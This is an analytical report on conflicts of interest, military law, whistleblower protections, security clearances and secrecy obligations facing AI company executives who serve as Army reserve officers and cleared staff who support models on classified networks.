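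Dru Brenner-Beck, a retired Army lawyer and former deputy general counsel for the Army's inspector general, told USA TODAY that the executives "have blatant conflicts of interest". The Army answered that their corporate ties are no more of a problem than those of other reservists, some of whom work for defence contractors. This is a fair point about the law, which is the same for everybody, but an engineer at a missile factory who drills with a local unit does not usually advise the Army's leaders on technology and is unlikely to own hundreds of millions of dollars of the company's stock.

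On July 1, 2025, the Democracy Defenders Fund, an advocacy group, asked the Defense Department's inspector general to investigate the appointments, according to MeriTalk. The group argued that the executives might favour their employers or give them non-public information. Nearly a year later, The Next Web reported the request but no investigation or findings. The inspector general has not announced any findings but could have opened an inquiry privately.

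The letter was probably wrong to describe the executives as overseeing the military's use of AI, since the Army says they only give advice. The worry about information is harder to answer. An executive who advises only on hiring may still learn which skills the Army lacks and what it will soon have to buy from outside. The ethics office forbids special government employees to disclose such information or trade on it, but an executive who learns it will still know it when he next plans a product.

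### Three tasks for one executive

A hypothetical executive heads technology at a company whose software detects hostile drones, and he owns $2 million of its stock. The Army orders him to two weeks of active duty for training, which makes him a special government employee subject to section 208. During those weeks, his superiors ask his advice on three subjects.

The first is how to recruit more software engineers. He would be participating, but a recruiting policy for the whole Army is probably too broad to be a particular matter, and it has no direct effect on sales of drone detectors, so he can give the advice. The $15,000 limit does not matter here, because a person needs an exemption only if there is a conflict. The answer would change if the Army wanted to recruit through a paid partnership with his company.

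Next, a general asks how the Army should defend its bases against drones. This is the hardest of the three cases to judge. If the executive says only that bases need several layers of defence and that soldiers should practise more often, he is probably discussing broad policy. If he recommends moving money from jammers to AI detection, and only six companies make AI detectors, his advice affects a distinct class of companies that includes his own. The effect on their sales may also be direct if the Army is about to set its budget. He would then have to recuse himself or get a waiver, because his stock is worth more than 130 times the $15,000 limit. It is also far above the higher limit, in the tens of thousands of dollars, for matters that affect a whole class of companies without naming any.

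A conversation can move from permitted to forbidden advice within a minute. A lawyer might approve "counter-drone strategy" in advance but not be in the room when the general asks which detectors work best. The executive would then have to notice the change himself and stop talking. The Army lists counter-drone strategy among the subjects the first four officers influenced, so this problem is probably not just hypothetical.

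The general then asks for advice on a particular detection system that the executive's company could supply. If the company is a realistic bidder, the executive may not give that advice. The planned purchase is a particular matter, advising on it counts as participating, and winning the contract would directly benefit both him and his employer. He would still be barred if somebody else chose the vendor or if he sold all his stock, because his employer's interest would still count as his own. The ethics office's guide has a similar example, in which an adviser may not join a discussion of whether to continue a weapons programme if he works for the manufacturer.

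Section 208 works best on the last request, where the money is easy to trace. It is weaker against advice that benefits the whole industry. An officer who persuades the Army to use AI in every headquarters may help his company more than one who wins it a single contract, yet he may never take part in a particular matter. Shannon French, a professor of military ethics at Case Western Reserve University, told USA TODAY that "tremendous AI hype" from these companies was driving the appointments more than the military's needs were. If she is right, recusal from individual contracts would do little to limit that influence.

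### Rules that run one way

The ethics rules protect the Army's decisions from a company's interests, but critics could fairly object that a company's safety decisions have no comparable protection from the Army's interests.

The objection is correct about the conflict statute. Section 208 covers only what a person does "as a Government officer or employee". Suppose the invented executive is back at his company when its safety team finds that the drone detector sometimes mistakes small passenger planes for drones and asks to delay delivery by three months. Section 208 would require him to leave the room if the Army discussed buying the detector while he was in uniform, but it would not stop him from running the company's meeting about the delay and overruling the safety team, even if he had just spent two weeks with officers who are desperate for the product.

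A few other ethics rules offer a little protection. Special government employees may not use their titles or positions to coerce or induce anyone to give them or another person a benefit. That might cover an executive who told the safety team that, as a lieutenant colonel, he was ordering them to approve the detector, but not one who had come to see the question as the Army does, which is the more likely effect of a commission.

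Recusal can also get in the way of a warning, because the statute applies to advice against a product as well as advice in favour of it. If the executive thinks his company's detector is dangerous, he generally can't argue for rejecting it in the Army's evaluation, because the decision would still affect his employer's finances. He can't freely criticise a competitor's detector there either, since his company might win the business. These limits are reasonable because an official can't easily tell an honest warning from an attack on a rival, but they mean the executive needs a waiver or some other way to report the danger.

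The best reply to the objection is that companies can protect themselves. Corporate officers already owe their company a duty of loyalty, and a board can bar an executive from decisions about military products or make him choose between the job and the commission. The public has no such control over an Army officer, so it needs a criminal law. A company that sells to the military already has plenty of reason to please the Army, and a $200 million contract probably puts more pressure on a safety team than one executive's part-time commission.

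The point about contracts is persuasive. At a company like Palantir, which has sold to the military for years, a commission probably adds little to the existing pressure. It could matter more at a company that is still deciding how much military work to accept.

The duty of loyalty is less reassuring because it protects the company and its shareholders, not the passengers in a small plane. If the Army wants the detector early and the company wants to be paid early, their interests align, so the board may see no conflict to manage. A company could address this by barring anyone who holds a commission from deciding whether a product is safe enough for the military. Public accounts of Detachment 201 do not mention such a rule at Meta, Palantir or Cloudflare.

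## An officer's duty and an executive's freedom to object

Without such a rule, an executive with a commission has to decide for himself how to balance his duties to the company and the Army. The company can fire him for refusing an instruction, but the Army can court-martial him for disobeying a lawful order.

### What he owes the Army and the company

Officers swear to support and defend the Constitution and to carry out their duties faithfully. They do not swear to obey the president, as enlisted soldiers do, but military law still requires them to obey lawful orders. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook for military trials, an order may not interfere in someone's private affairs without a valid military purpose. An officer must refuse a plainly criminal order, such as one to shoot prisoners, but may not refuse a lawful order just because it offends his conscience.

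Many safety objections to AI concern things that are lawful. Suppose a commander orders a unit to plan its patrols with a model that misreads one map in fifty. The order may be foolish, but it is probably legal. An officer can argue against it and might well persuade the commander, but if he doesn't, he has to obey.

An executive owes his company duties of care and loyalty. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, care means informing himself properly before he decides, and loyalty means putting the company's interests ahead of his own. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that officers must also watch for signs of serious trouble in their own area and report them upward. An executive who knowingly hides a dangerous defect from the board may therefore break his duty. But judges rarely second-guess a decision that an informed executive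 made in good faith, so he can usually support or oppose a delay without much fear of a lawsuit.

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose charters state a public purpose. Their directors must balance that purpose against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects. This duty makes it easier for the board to defend holding back a profitable model, but does not require the board to hold one back. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors balance these interests. Meta, Palantir and Cloudflare are ordinary corporations.

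### When military law applies

The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the armed forces, covers a part-time officer only while he is on duty. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, it applies to reservists on active duty and during drills, formally called "inactive-duty training". If an executive has orders to drill on Saturday and Sunday, the military code can cover his journey to the base, his lunch break, Saturday night and his journey home. It no longer applies when he is back at the company on Monday morning. If he advises a general by phone from his office, it applies only if the Army has formally put him on duty for the call.

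The Army can order a reservist back to face trial for an offence he committed on duty, but not for something he did on a civilian day. The court can't sentence him to confinement unless the head of his service approved the recall. Ordinary criminal law, including the law against leaking secrets, still applies to him both on duty and on civilian days.

Article 88 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice makes it a crime for a commissioned officer to use "contemptuous words" against the president, Congress, the secretary of defense and certain other officials, according to the U.S. Code. American military law has banned disrespectful language about civilian leaders since 1775, according to the 960th Cyberspace Wing's *Article 88*. The article does not cover remarks about generals or software, so an officer who said on duty that a model can't tell a tractor from a tank would not break it. He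 might break it if he called the secretary of defense a crook. The Manual for Courts-Martial allows forceful criticism of the listed officials in a political discussion if it is not personally contemptuous, but the truth of a contemptuous remark is no defence.

A call-up would greatly extend the time these rules apply. If the president declares an emergency, the government can call up reservists for up to two years without their consent. Even without an emergency, the Army can order a reservist to serve up to 15 days a year. A called-up executive would be under military law at all times, including when he checked his company email on weekends.

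Leaving the detachment might not end this risk. An officer who still owes years of service can move to the Individual Ready Reserve, whose members mostly do not drill but whom the government can still call up in an emergency. For some smaller missions, it can also call up members who volunteered for a special mobilisation category, according to the U.S. Code (2023).

### The attempt to punish Senator Kelly

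Mark Kelly, a senator from Arizona, retired from the Navy as a captain in 2011. On November 18, 2025, he and five other Democratic members of Congress released a video telling service members that they could refuse illegal orders. The Trump administration had been sending National Guard troops into American cities and attacking boats that it said were smuggling drugs. President Trump accused the lawmakers of sedition.

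Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees’ Speech?* reports that Kelly was the only one of the six whom the military could still discipline, because he was a military retiree. On January 5, 2026, War Department head Pete Hegseth formally censured him for conduct unbecoming an officer and conduct harmful to good order and discipline. Hegseth also told the Navy to consider lowering Kelly's retirement rank, which would cut his pension, and warned that he could face prosecution if he continued. OPB's *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly’s punishment* (2026) reports that a Washington grand jury declined in February to indict any of the six.

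Kelly sued, and on February 11 Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the punishment in *Kelly v. Hegseth* (2026). The government relied mainly on *Parker v. Levy*, in which the Supreme Court in 1974 upheld the conviction of an Army doctor who had urged soldiers to refuse to fight in Vietnam. The Court held that the military's need for obedience can justify limits on speech that would be unconstitutional for civilians. Leon replied that later cases had applied this reasoning only to people on active duty or to speech on military bases. A retired officer lives largely among civilians, so his remarks do not threaten discipline in the same way, and a senator has a particular duty to speak about policy. Leon's decision was preliminary, and he found only that Kelly would probably win.

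The government appealed. At a hearing on May 7, its lawyer John Bailey argued that a retired officer who wants none of the military's obligations must give up military benefits. The judges seemed to favour Kelly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*. The main issue was whether Parker v. Levy extends to retired officers (Reason, 2026). The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. It could decide the case on the narrower ground that Kelly is a senator, which would do little for other officers.

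A Detachment 201 member is freer than Kelly in one respect, because the military code covers the member only on duty. It covers Kelly every day because he retired from the regular Navy with pay. If a Detachment 201 member had made the same video on a civilian day, Hegseth could not have recalled him for a court-martial over it.

But the executive would have a weaker free-speech case, because he still serves. Leon cited without criticism Millican v. United States, in which a court upheld the discipline of a reserve officer who had urged members of his squadron to disregard orders. The Army can also penalize an officer without a trial, by reprimanding him, taking away his duties or trying to discharge him. Albert Glines, an Air Force reserve captain on active duty, circulated petitions against the service's grooming rules on a base without permission, and his commander removed him from active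 duty. He challenged the regulations that required permission, and the Supreme Court upheld them in 1980. His case is relevant to AI employees who join up, because many AI employees protest by signing petitions.

### What the whistleblower law protects

The Military Whistleblower Protection Act bars anyone from stopping a member of the armed forces from lawfully communicating with a member of Congress or an inspector general. It also bars reprisals, such as taking away an assignment or withholding a promotion. The U.S. Code's *Protected communications; prohibition of retaliatory personnel actions* extends this protection to a member who is only preparing a complaint, or whose superiors think he is.

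The law protects an officer's lawful communications with Congress or an inspector general on any subject. It protects what he tells his commander only if he reasonably believes he has evidence of certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including lawbreaking, gross mismanagement and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Telling his commander that a particular model produces made-up drug doses should qualify. Telling him that the whole AI race is reckless probably does not, though the officer could lawfully say the same to a senator.

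The list of protected recipients includes neither reporters nor a company's safety team. The law gives an executive little protection against a civilian employer, because it works through military investigations and corrections to military records. But a person under military law who retaliates can face up to three years' confinement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Military Whistleblowers* (2020).

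The law does protect part-time officers in practice, though sometimes only after they have been punished. In December 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general announced a finding that an Army colonel and a civilian official had removed an Army Reserve colonel from duties at an Army War College seminar because the reservist had contacted members of Congress (DoD OIG's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* (2025)). A Detachment 201 officer would be easy to punish in the same way, since his work consists of giving advice and generals can stop asking for it.

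Inspectors general may also have become less willing to pursue complaints. In a memo of September 30, 2025, Hegseth ordered them to judge the credibility of every complaint within seven days and dismiss any that were not credible, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth orders IG overhaul sparks oversight alarm*. He wanted to stop baseless investigations, but current and former officials feared that real wrongdoing would go unreported or unexamined, as Reuters' *'Assault on oversight'* (2025) reports. The Government Accountability Project's *Truth-Telling in the Military* (2026), a guide for service members thinking of reporting wrongdoing, describes the whole accountability system as under strain. The memo left the statute unchanged, but seven days is not long for an investigator without technical training to judge whether a complaint about a model's behaviour is credible.

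### Voting on a model the Army wants

Suppose a technology executive who is also an Army officer sits on the committee that decides whether his company will release a new model. The Army wants the model by spring. The safety team has found that the model sometimes helps users write malware, and asks for another four months.

On a civilian day, military law does not affect his vote. He must inform himself and vote for what he honestly thinks is best for the company, and he must declare his commission if the company requires him to declare outside roles. The Army has no authority to order him to vote yes. Even during his two weeks of active duty, such an order would probably be unlawful because it would interfere with his private affairs.

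It is less clear whether he should vote at all. Delaware courts usually look for a conflict in money or close personal ties, and a reserve officer's pay is trivial to a rich executive. They have also held that a director of two companies owes full loyalty to both. No well-known case applies that rule to a reserve commission. A lawyer might well advise him to abstain, but the law does not obviously require it.

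Social pressure could affect him more than any of these rules. He knows the officers who are waiting for the model and may have promised them that industry would move faster. His colleagues may defer to him when he describes what soldiers need, even though he knows no more about the malware problem than they do. But his rank could also help the safety team, because it would be harder to dismiss them as hostile to the military if a lieutenant colonel votes for the delay.

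No public evidence shows that a Detachment 201 member has changed a safety decision at his company, in either direction. DefenseScoop's account of the unit's first year, which covers the members' advice to the Army and the limits on it, mentions no such case. This is only weak evidence that none has, because companies seldom publish how their executives voted.

### A danger that he learns about on duty

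Suppose the executive spends a week with an Army unit that uses his company's model to plan fuel deliveries. He notices that when a depot's report is missing, the model makes up a plausible figure instead of leaving a blank. The company's safety team has never seen this, and hospitals use the same model to order medicine.

He may tell his Army superiors, and the whistleblower law should protect him if he does, because invented figures in a hospital are a specific danger to the public. If the finding is classified, he may not describe it to uncleared colleagues. Even if it is unclassified, the ethics rules forbid him to share non-public information from his Army work without permission. His company would normally expect him to report a sign of serious trouble, but that duty does not entitle him to break these rules.

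The law does not settle how far he can act on what he knows without revealing it. He could ask the safety team to test the model on incomplete records, a sensible test that anybody might propose. But if he had never shown an interest in missing records, the request would reveal much of the finding. The safest course is to ask the Army to report the problem to the company, either with the classified details removed or through the company's cleared staff. The Army can do this quickly if it wants to, but it might refuse or take months, and the public accounts of Detachment 201 do not describe a procedure for it.

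Here nearly all the pressure is to stay silent. His hosts may not want the company to hear that their fuel plans were wrong, and he may worry about looking like an executive who joined the Army to collect information for his employer. If he says nothing, nobody at the company will know that he could have warned them. So a commission probably weakens safety dissent more here than in the vote on the new model. But he would not have seen the fault without the commission, and if he reports it to the Army, at least one of the two organisations will know about it.

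### Criticising the military on a civilian day

Finally, suppose he wants to write a newspaper article arguing that the military is using AI to choose targets before the technology is reliable enough. He would write it at home on a Tuesday, out of uniform, and rely only on published research.

The military code does not cover him that day, so the Army could not court-martial him for the article even if he insulted the president in it. He must still keep secrets, and he should make clear that he is not speaking for the Army.

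What the Army may do without a trial is unsettled. If it removed him from the detachment over the article, he could argue that the government had punished him for protected speech. Leon's reasoning about retired officers would help him a little, since he too spends most of his life among civilians. The government would answer that he still advises generals, who need to trust him. His chances would depend a good deal on what he wrote. An article saying that the models make too many mistakes would be fairly easy to defend, but a call for soldiers to switch them off would be much closer to what Levy and the officer in Millican did.

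A civilian executive is not entirely free to write the article either. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers, many of which would fire a senior executive who publicly attacked a major customer. So the commission may remove a freedom that he would rarely have used. The loss matters more for someone whose company tolerates public criticism, or who has left the company but still owes the Army several years of service.

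Fear of punishment could keep him quiet even if he would win in court. Forty-one former military leaders and retired officers told Leon in a brief that many veterans were staying out of public debates because they feared reprisals. They were writing in support of Kelly and did not measure how many people had gone silent, but the claim is plausible. Kelly had a Senate seat and lawyers who could get him into court within a week of his censure. A part-time officer who wants to stay in his unit can avoid the problem by not sending the article.

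## Cleared staff at AI companies: how they are cleared, how many there are, and what they do

Civilians who keep AI models running on classified networks can't start that work until the government has cleared both them and their company. An engineer with a clean record may wait months because officials still have questions about one of her company's investors.

### Clearing a company

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an agency or cleared contractor can sponsor a company for a clearance only if the sponsor needs the company to see classified information to carry out a contract or compete for one. An AI developer therefore couldn't get a clearance just so its safety team could study how the military uses models, unless some agency wanted the study.

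The company must also report its foreign ties, which can be complicated for AI developers because they raise money from all over the world. The remedies in the Code of Federal Regulations depend on how much power a foreign investor has. If a foreign government's investment fund buys 3% of an AI company and gets no say over its board, the board may only need to pass a resolution that identifies the fund and certifies that it will have no access to classified information. If the fund has a right to a board seat, the company may have to give another seat to a cleared American from outside the company. If the fund effectively controls the company, the fund may have to hand its votes to cleared Americans whom the government has approved.

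Officials also look at the company's leaders. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures*, the senior manager must stay fully informed about the company's classified work. The company can exclude another leader from classified information instead of getting them cleared, but its board must state that the person's position would not let them adversely affect the company's classified contracts.

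That statement could be awkward for a company that takes safety seriously. Suppose its chief scientist is French and decides whether each model is safe to release. She can't get a clearance, so the company would probably have to exclude her. But if she can veto a classified deployment, an official might suspect that she could adversely affect the contract. The company could reply that stopping an unsafe deployment helps the customer, but it might find it easier to leave her out of decisions about classified work.

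DCSA, the agency that vets contractors, publishes no typical processing time for companies. Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance* reports that the agency handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages of paperwork a year and sends back 67% of them as incomplete. DCSA aims to vet 90% of companies within 14 days of receiving their package. But that target excludes the time a company spends finding a sponsor and preparing its forms, and changes to its ownership arrangements can take several more weeks.

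### Anthropic's eighteen months

Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months. The public record doesn't show how long each step took.

When DCSA granted the clearance, Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). So a company can refuse some uses of its product on safety grounds and still pass the vetting.

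The clearance didn't let Anthropic watch what the military did with Claude. The court found that Anthropic has no direct view of this. A safeguard on Claude Gov records risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores.

A company can also lose its clearance without doing anything wrong, because DCSA may end it once the company no longer needs access to classified information. By September 2026 most of Anthropic's classified military work had moved to other suppliers. If its remaining customers for classified work left too, Anthropic could eventually have to find a sponsor and go through the clearance process again.

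### Clearing a person

A cleared AI company can request a clearance for an engineer it hires to support a model on a Top Secret network. The Code of Federal Regulations requires companies to keep such requests to a minimum and forbids them to build up a "cache of cleared employees", so a company can't clear its whole safety team in case something goes wrong later.

The engineer proves her citizenship, gives her fingerprints and fills in a long questionnaire about her past. The company's security officer checks that her answers are complete but is not allowed to share them with her boss. Government investigators then search records and may interview her family, friends, neighbours and former colleagues. Some agencies also require a polygraph test. A first Top Secret clearance costs the government more than $5,000, according to *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report by the Institute for Law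 & AI (LawAI).

Next, an official called an adjudicator weighs the results under guidelines that cover matters such as foreign contacts and drug use. Experts told LawAI that some agencies have almost no tolerance for past drug use, while others may overlook it if it happened several years ago. If the engineer passes, she signs a secrecy agreement and can start classified work.

An employee of a defence contractor waits an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one, according to ClearanceJobs, a job board for people with clearances. The 243 days consist of 20 to start the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for the adjudicator's decision. Hiring more investigators could therefore shorten only the investigation, which is less than half of the wait.

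These waits are longer than the 227 and 156 days in ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), but they don't prove that the process has slowed down, because the earlier figures covered only the fastest 90% of cases and the new ones are averages of all cases. Older statistics are even less reliable. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that much of the official data for 2020 to 2024 understated how long clearances take. But a real slowdown could be coming, because DCSA's pending investigations grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the summer, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

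If early checks turn up nothing worrying, the government can give the engineer temporary access, normally for up to a year, while she waits for the final decision. It can also withdraw that access, and she can't appeal. If she raises an unwelcome concern during that time, she will have less protection than a colleague whose clearance is final.

The quickest way for a company to get cleared staff is to hire people who already have clearances. The government normally accepts a current clearance from a previous job, although someone who has had no classified access for more than 24 months needs a new one. This favours people from the military, intelligence agencies and defence contractors. They know how a classified office works, but few of them will have spent years studying how AI models fail. A safety researcher from a university will usually have to go through the whole clearance process.

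### What they do

Job advertisements are the best public source of information about this workforce. Most of those that describe the work in detail come from OpenAI, so they may not be typical of the industry.

| Job | Company | Clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer placed with government customers | OpenAI | Active Top Secret, with access to compartmented intelligence |
| Engineer for government cyber work | OpenAI | The same, plus a full-scope polygraph |
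| Lead for government cyber tests of models | OpenAI | Top Secret, with access to compartmented intelligence |
| Security manager for specially restricted programmes | OpenAI | The same, plus a counterintelligence polygraph |
| Security and cryptography researcher | OpenAI | None at first, but must be eligible for sponsorship |
| Public-sector compliance specialist | Anthropic | Helpful but not necessary |

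The engineers are probably the first company employees to see a model fail in military use. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer, Gov* describes people who work inside defence and intelligence agencies, build applications for them and spend up to half their time travelling. They also pass lessons back to OpenAI's research and product teams, as do the cyber engineers in its *Applied AI Engineer*. So reporting a problem is part of the job, as far as secrecy allows. But an engineer in the first role is also supposed to help customers adopt the models and get systems working quickly, so she may be working against her own targets if she recommends switching one off.

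Sales staff need clearances because customers can't otherwise describe secret problems to them. Groz, writing in *The American Prospect* in August 2026, reported that OpenAI was hiring more sales staff with Top Secret clearances. Anthropic was looking for someone to run its national security sales, for up to $700,000 a year, while still fighting the Pentagon's ban in court. Anthropic's *Security GRC Specialist, Public Sector* describes a compliance specialist who gets government approval for the computer systems that run the models.

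OpenAI began building its security staff before it had a classified agreement with the Pentagon. It posted *Industrial Security Lead* (2026) on February 5, about three weeks before the deal. The manager in OpenAI's *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)* runs security for the most restricted programmes and has the authority to stop or escalate anything that would break the security rules. None of the other jobs in the table carries similar authority to stop an unsafe model.

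Other security staff protect the company from foreign spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AI companies have been hiring people from American intelligence agencies for this purpose. If these employees hold current clearances and need the information, the government can share classified threat reports with them. It might warn them, for example, that a foreign intelligence service is trying to recruit one of the company's researchers.

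Safety researchers are the hardest group to find in the advertisements. The nearest match is OpenAI's *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead*, which pays up to $342,000 a year and involves working with the government on tests of what models can do in cyberattacks and cyber defence. OpenAI linked the job to new government testing, probably under the presidential order of June 2, 2026. That order could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, although companies take part voluntarily, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

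But the evaluation lead is on OpenAI's policy staff. Technical leaders in its safety and security teams will often design the tests and interpret the results. If they aren't cleared, the person cleared to hear a classified result won't be the one best able to explain it. OpenAI has said that cleared safety researchers are involved in its Pentagon agreement, but it doesn't seem to have said how many it has.

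### How many there are

No AI company appears to have published how many of its employees hold clearances. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees in July 2026, according to *OpenAI Org Chart* (Palazzolo, 2026). If, for illustration, 200 of them held clearances, they would make up less than 5% of the company. OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist* describes the work of handling clearances and access as a "high-volume operational queue". That suggests more than a handful of cleared employees, but one employee can generate many requests for visits, briefings and access to particular programmes.

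The most widely available numbers count job advertisements rather than cleared staff at AI companies. In the first quarter of 2026, 88 advertisements on ClearanceJobs mentioned Anthropic or related skills, compared with 89 in all of 2025, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic Claude users stay the course at Defense Department*. At that rate, the 2026 total would be almost four times the 2025 total. Of the 88 advertisements, 61 also mentioned OpenAI.

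The employers that the Miami Herald identified in the wider data are contractors that install and run other companies' technology. Leidos placed 51 advertisements between 2022 and 2026 for people with experience of OpenAI's systems, and KBR sought 21 such people. These workers would not be OpenAI employees. An advertisement may also cover several vacancies or never lead to a hire. The rise is good evidence that contractors wanted more cleared people who could use Claude, but almost no evidence of how many cleared people Anthropic employs.

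Contractors' staff still matter for safety dissent. A Leidos analyst might see a model invent a source in an intelligence summary long before anyone at the model's developer does. She can tell her boss, but she may never have met anyone on the developer's safety team. Even if every frontier developer had an excellent procedure for its own employees to raise concerns, she might not be able to use it.

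Hiring figures for counterintelligence, the work of stopping foreign spies, can also be a misleading guide to how many staff are cleared. Anthropic made nine such hires in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). Some of these 56 people may have no clearance, and the total leaves out cleared engineers and sales staff.

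### The citizenship divide

Foreign citizens can't hold a clearance, but a few receive a limited authorisation that covers only one project, up to the Secret level, according to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*. The government grants one only if the person has rare skills that a contract urgently needs and no suitable American is readily available. The authorisation doesn't cover intelligence information at any level.

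Suppose a Canadian researcher built the part of a model that recognises vehicles, and the model, running on a Secret network, starts to mistake ambulances for military trucks. The government could let her see the evidence if nobody else could fix the fault in time. If an American colleague could fix it, even if less well, she would probably not qualify. If the fault appeared on a Top Secret network, she couldn't see the evidence however badly the military needed her. The company might be able to recreate the fault with unclassified pictures and show her those, but only if somebody with a clearance understood the fault well enough.

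Nobody seems to have published how many researchers at the leading AI companies are foreign citizens. LawAI says that immigrants make up a large share of the top AI talent in the United States, but gives no number. A count of immigrants would overstate how many researchers cannot get clearances, because immigrants who have become citizens can get them. The share of non-citizens on a particular safety team matters more, and only the company knows it.

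The divide can also affect who is hired for research jobs. OpenAI's listing *Security Researcher, Trusted Computing and Cryptography* doesn't require a current clearance, but candidates must be eligible to be sponsored for one. In practice this probably excludes most foreign citizens, even from any unclassified parts of the job. If companies apply the same condition to safety jobs, they will draw their cleared safety teams from a smaller pool than their other research teams.

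### The case for clearing more experts

LawAI wants the government to clear outside AI experts before it needs them. Its report describes seven possible crises, including a model that spreads itself across computer networks and a military system that misreads a situation and causes an accidental escalation. The government would need specialists within days or weeks, but most of them work for companies, universities and nonprofits. Even the government's faster hiring procedures routinely take three to six months, and a clearance can take longer.

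Its most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. Members would get their clearances in advance, keep their ordinary jobs and train together regularly. In a crisis they would work briefly for the government as special government employees, a legal category that also covers some reserve officers. Unlike the members of Detachment 201, they would not need a military rank. The report suggests several places that could house the corps, including the Department of Energy and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

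The report also recommends wider use of temporary clearances, which can save several months, though some agencies restrict them so heavily that they are of little use. Another option is to keep cleared contractors on standby. An agency could probably reconcile this with the ban on building a pool of cleared employees by making standby work part of a classified contract.

A reserve corps would have some of the same difficulties as Detachment 201. Many experts own shares in AI companies and won't want to sell them for a few weeks of government service. Their employers may also refuse to release them, since a developer whose model has just caused a national emergency will want to keep its best safety researchers. The corps also wouldn't help experts who are not American citizens.

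The case for preparing early is still strong, because the government can do the slow part in advance at a modest cost. A hundred new Top Secret clearances would cost roughly half a million dollars at LawAI's starting price, although running the corps would cost much more. Most members might never see a classified file, but if a model failed on a secret network, officials could at least show the evidence to someone who understood it.

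A crisis corps would be less useful against a fault that does its damage slowly. If a model misidentifies one ambulance in fifty, for example, nobody is likely to call up the reserves. To catch that kind of failure, an agency could pay the developer to investigate errors as part of its ordinary classified contract. The company could then request clearances for a few of its safety researchers, who would need to see classified information to do the work.

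## What a cleared employee must keep secret and must report

A newly cleared safety researcher must sign a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, with the US government. Her employer is not a party to it, so the company can't relax the terms or release her from them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, only the Director of National Intelligence can waive the form.

### The agreement, clause by clause

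The first paragraph broadly defines what she must protect. It includes unmarked information, anything she hears in conversation, and information that officials are still deciding whether to classify. If an officer mentions over lunch that his unit uses her company's model to pick which ships to board, she must keep that secret even though no document was marked classified.

In the third paragraph she promises "never" to pass classified information to anyone unless she has officially verified that the person may receive it, or has written permission from the responsible agency. If she isn't sure whether something is classified, she must ask an authorised official before telling anyone who lacks access.

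Standard Form 312 doesn't require her to submit everything she writes for review. But a second agreement, for people with access to compartmented intelligence, requires them to submit any text that might contain or describe such intelligence, including fiction. The agency has 30 working days to respond. Most of the OpenAI jobs with public clearance requirements call for this access. Contractors must also complete any review a classified contract requires before publishing information about it, even if the information is unclassified, which could delay a paper on how often a model failed.

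A cleared employee who publishes without a required review can lose the earnings even if the text contains no secrets. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without first submitting it for review, as his CIA agreement required. The government didn't claim in court that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from it.

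Standard Form 312 has similar penalties. The government can end her clearance, ask a court to block a disclosure, claim any money she makes from one, and prosecute her. Her duties under the form last for life unless the government releases her in writing. Thirty years after she leaves for a university, she still must not describe the classified information she saw unless the government has declassified it.

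The tenth paragraph of the agreement preserves existing rights to communicate with Congress and to tell an inspector general about lawbreaking, mismanagement or a specific danger to public safety. The government added this paragraph in a 2013 revision, when nearly 5 million people held clearances, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*. It creates no new rights, so its value to a contractor's employee depends on which whistleblower laws cover her.

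### The secrecy crimes

The form warns signers about several criminal laws, two of which matter most here. The older is 18 U.S.C. § 793, part of the Espionage Act of 1917. It sets a prison term of up to ten years for anyone who wilfully gives "information relating to the national defense" to a person not entitled to it. If an employee passes on something she knows, rather than a document, prosecutors must also show she had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. A warning that a military model fails in fog would probably meet that test, because an enemy could use it to decide when to move.

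The other law, 18 U.S.C. § 798, covers classified information about codes, ciphers and the interception of communications. It also carries up to ten years in prison, and prosecutors don't have to show that the defendant had reason to expect harm. It could apply to an AI company employee who helps an intelligence agency test a model's ability to break codes.

Neither law has a public-interest defence, so a defendant can't win by persuading the jury that the disclosure helped the public more than it harmed the country. Samuel Morison, a Navy intelligence analyst, gave satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier to a magazine in 1984, and argued that the public should know about the Soviet build-up. A jury convicted him under section 793, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 1988. A judge can consider good motives at sentencing. Canada does have a narrow public-interest defence.

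There are reasons to refuse such a defence. An engineer who sees a single failure may not know what else her disclosure would reveal, and the government might have to expose more secrets in court to prove that she did harm. But without it, a person who correctly warns of a deadly fault has no better defence in law than a person who leaks out of vanity.

### Which facts about an AI system become secret

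Whether a fact about an AI system is classified depends largely on where it came from and what it would reveal. The examples below are invented, and an official could decide any of them differently.

| Fact | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A unit uses a model to plan supply runs to a secret base | Classified | The use reveals the base |
| A model mistook a fishing boat for a patrol boat during an operation | Probably classified | It reveals the operation and a weakness |
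| A model fails in fog in a test on a secret network | Probably classified | An enemy could exploit it |
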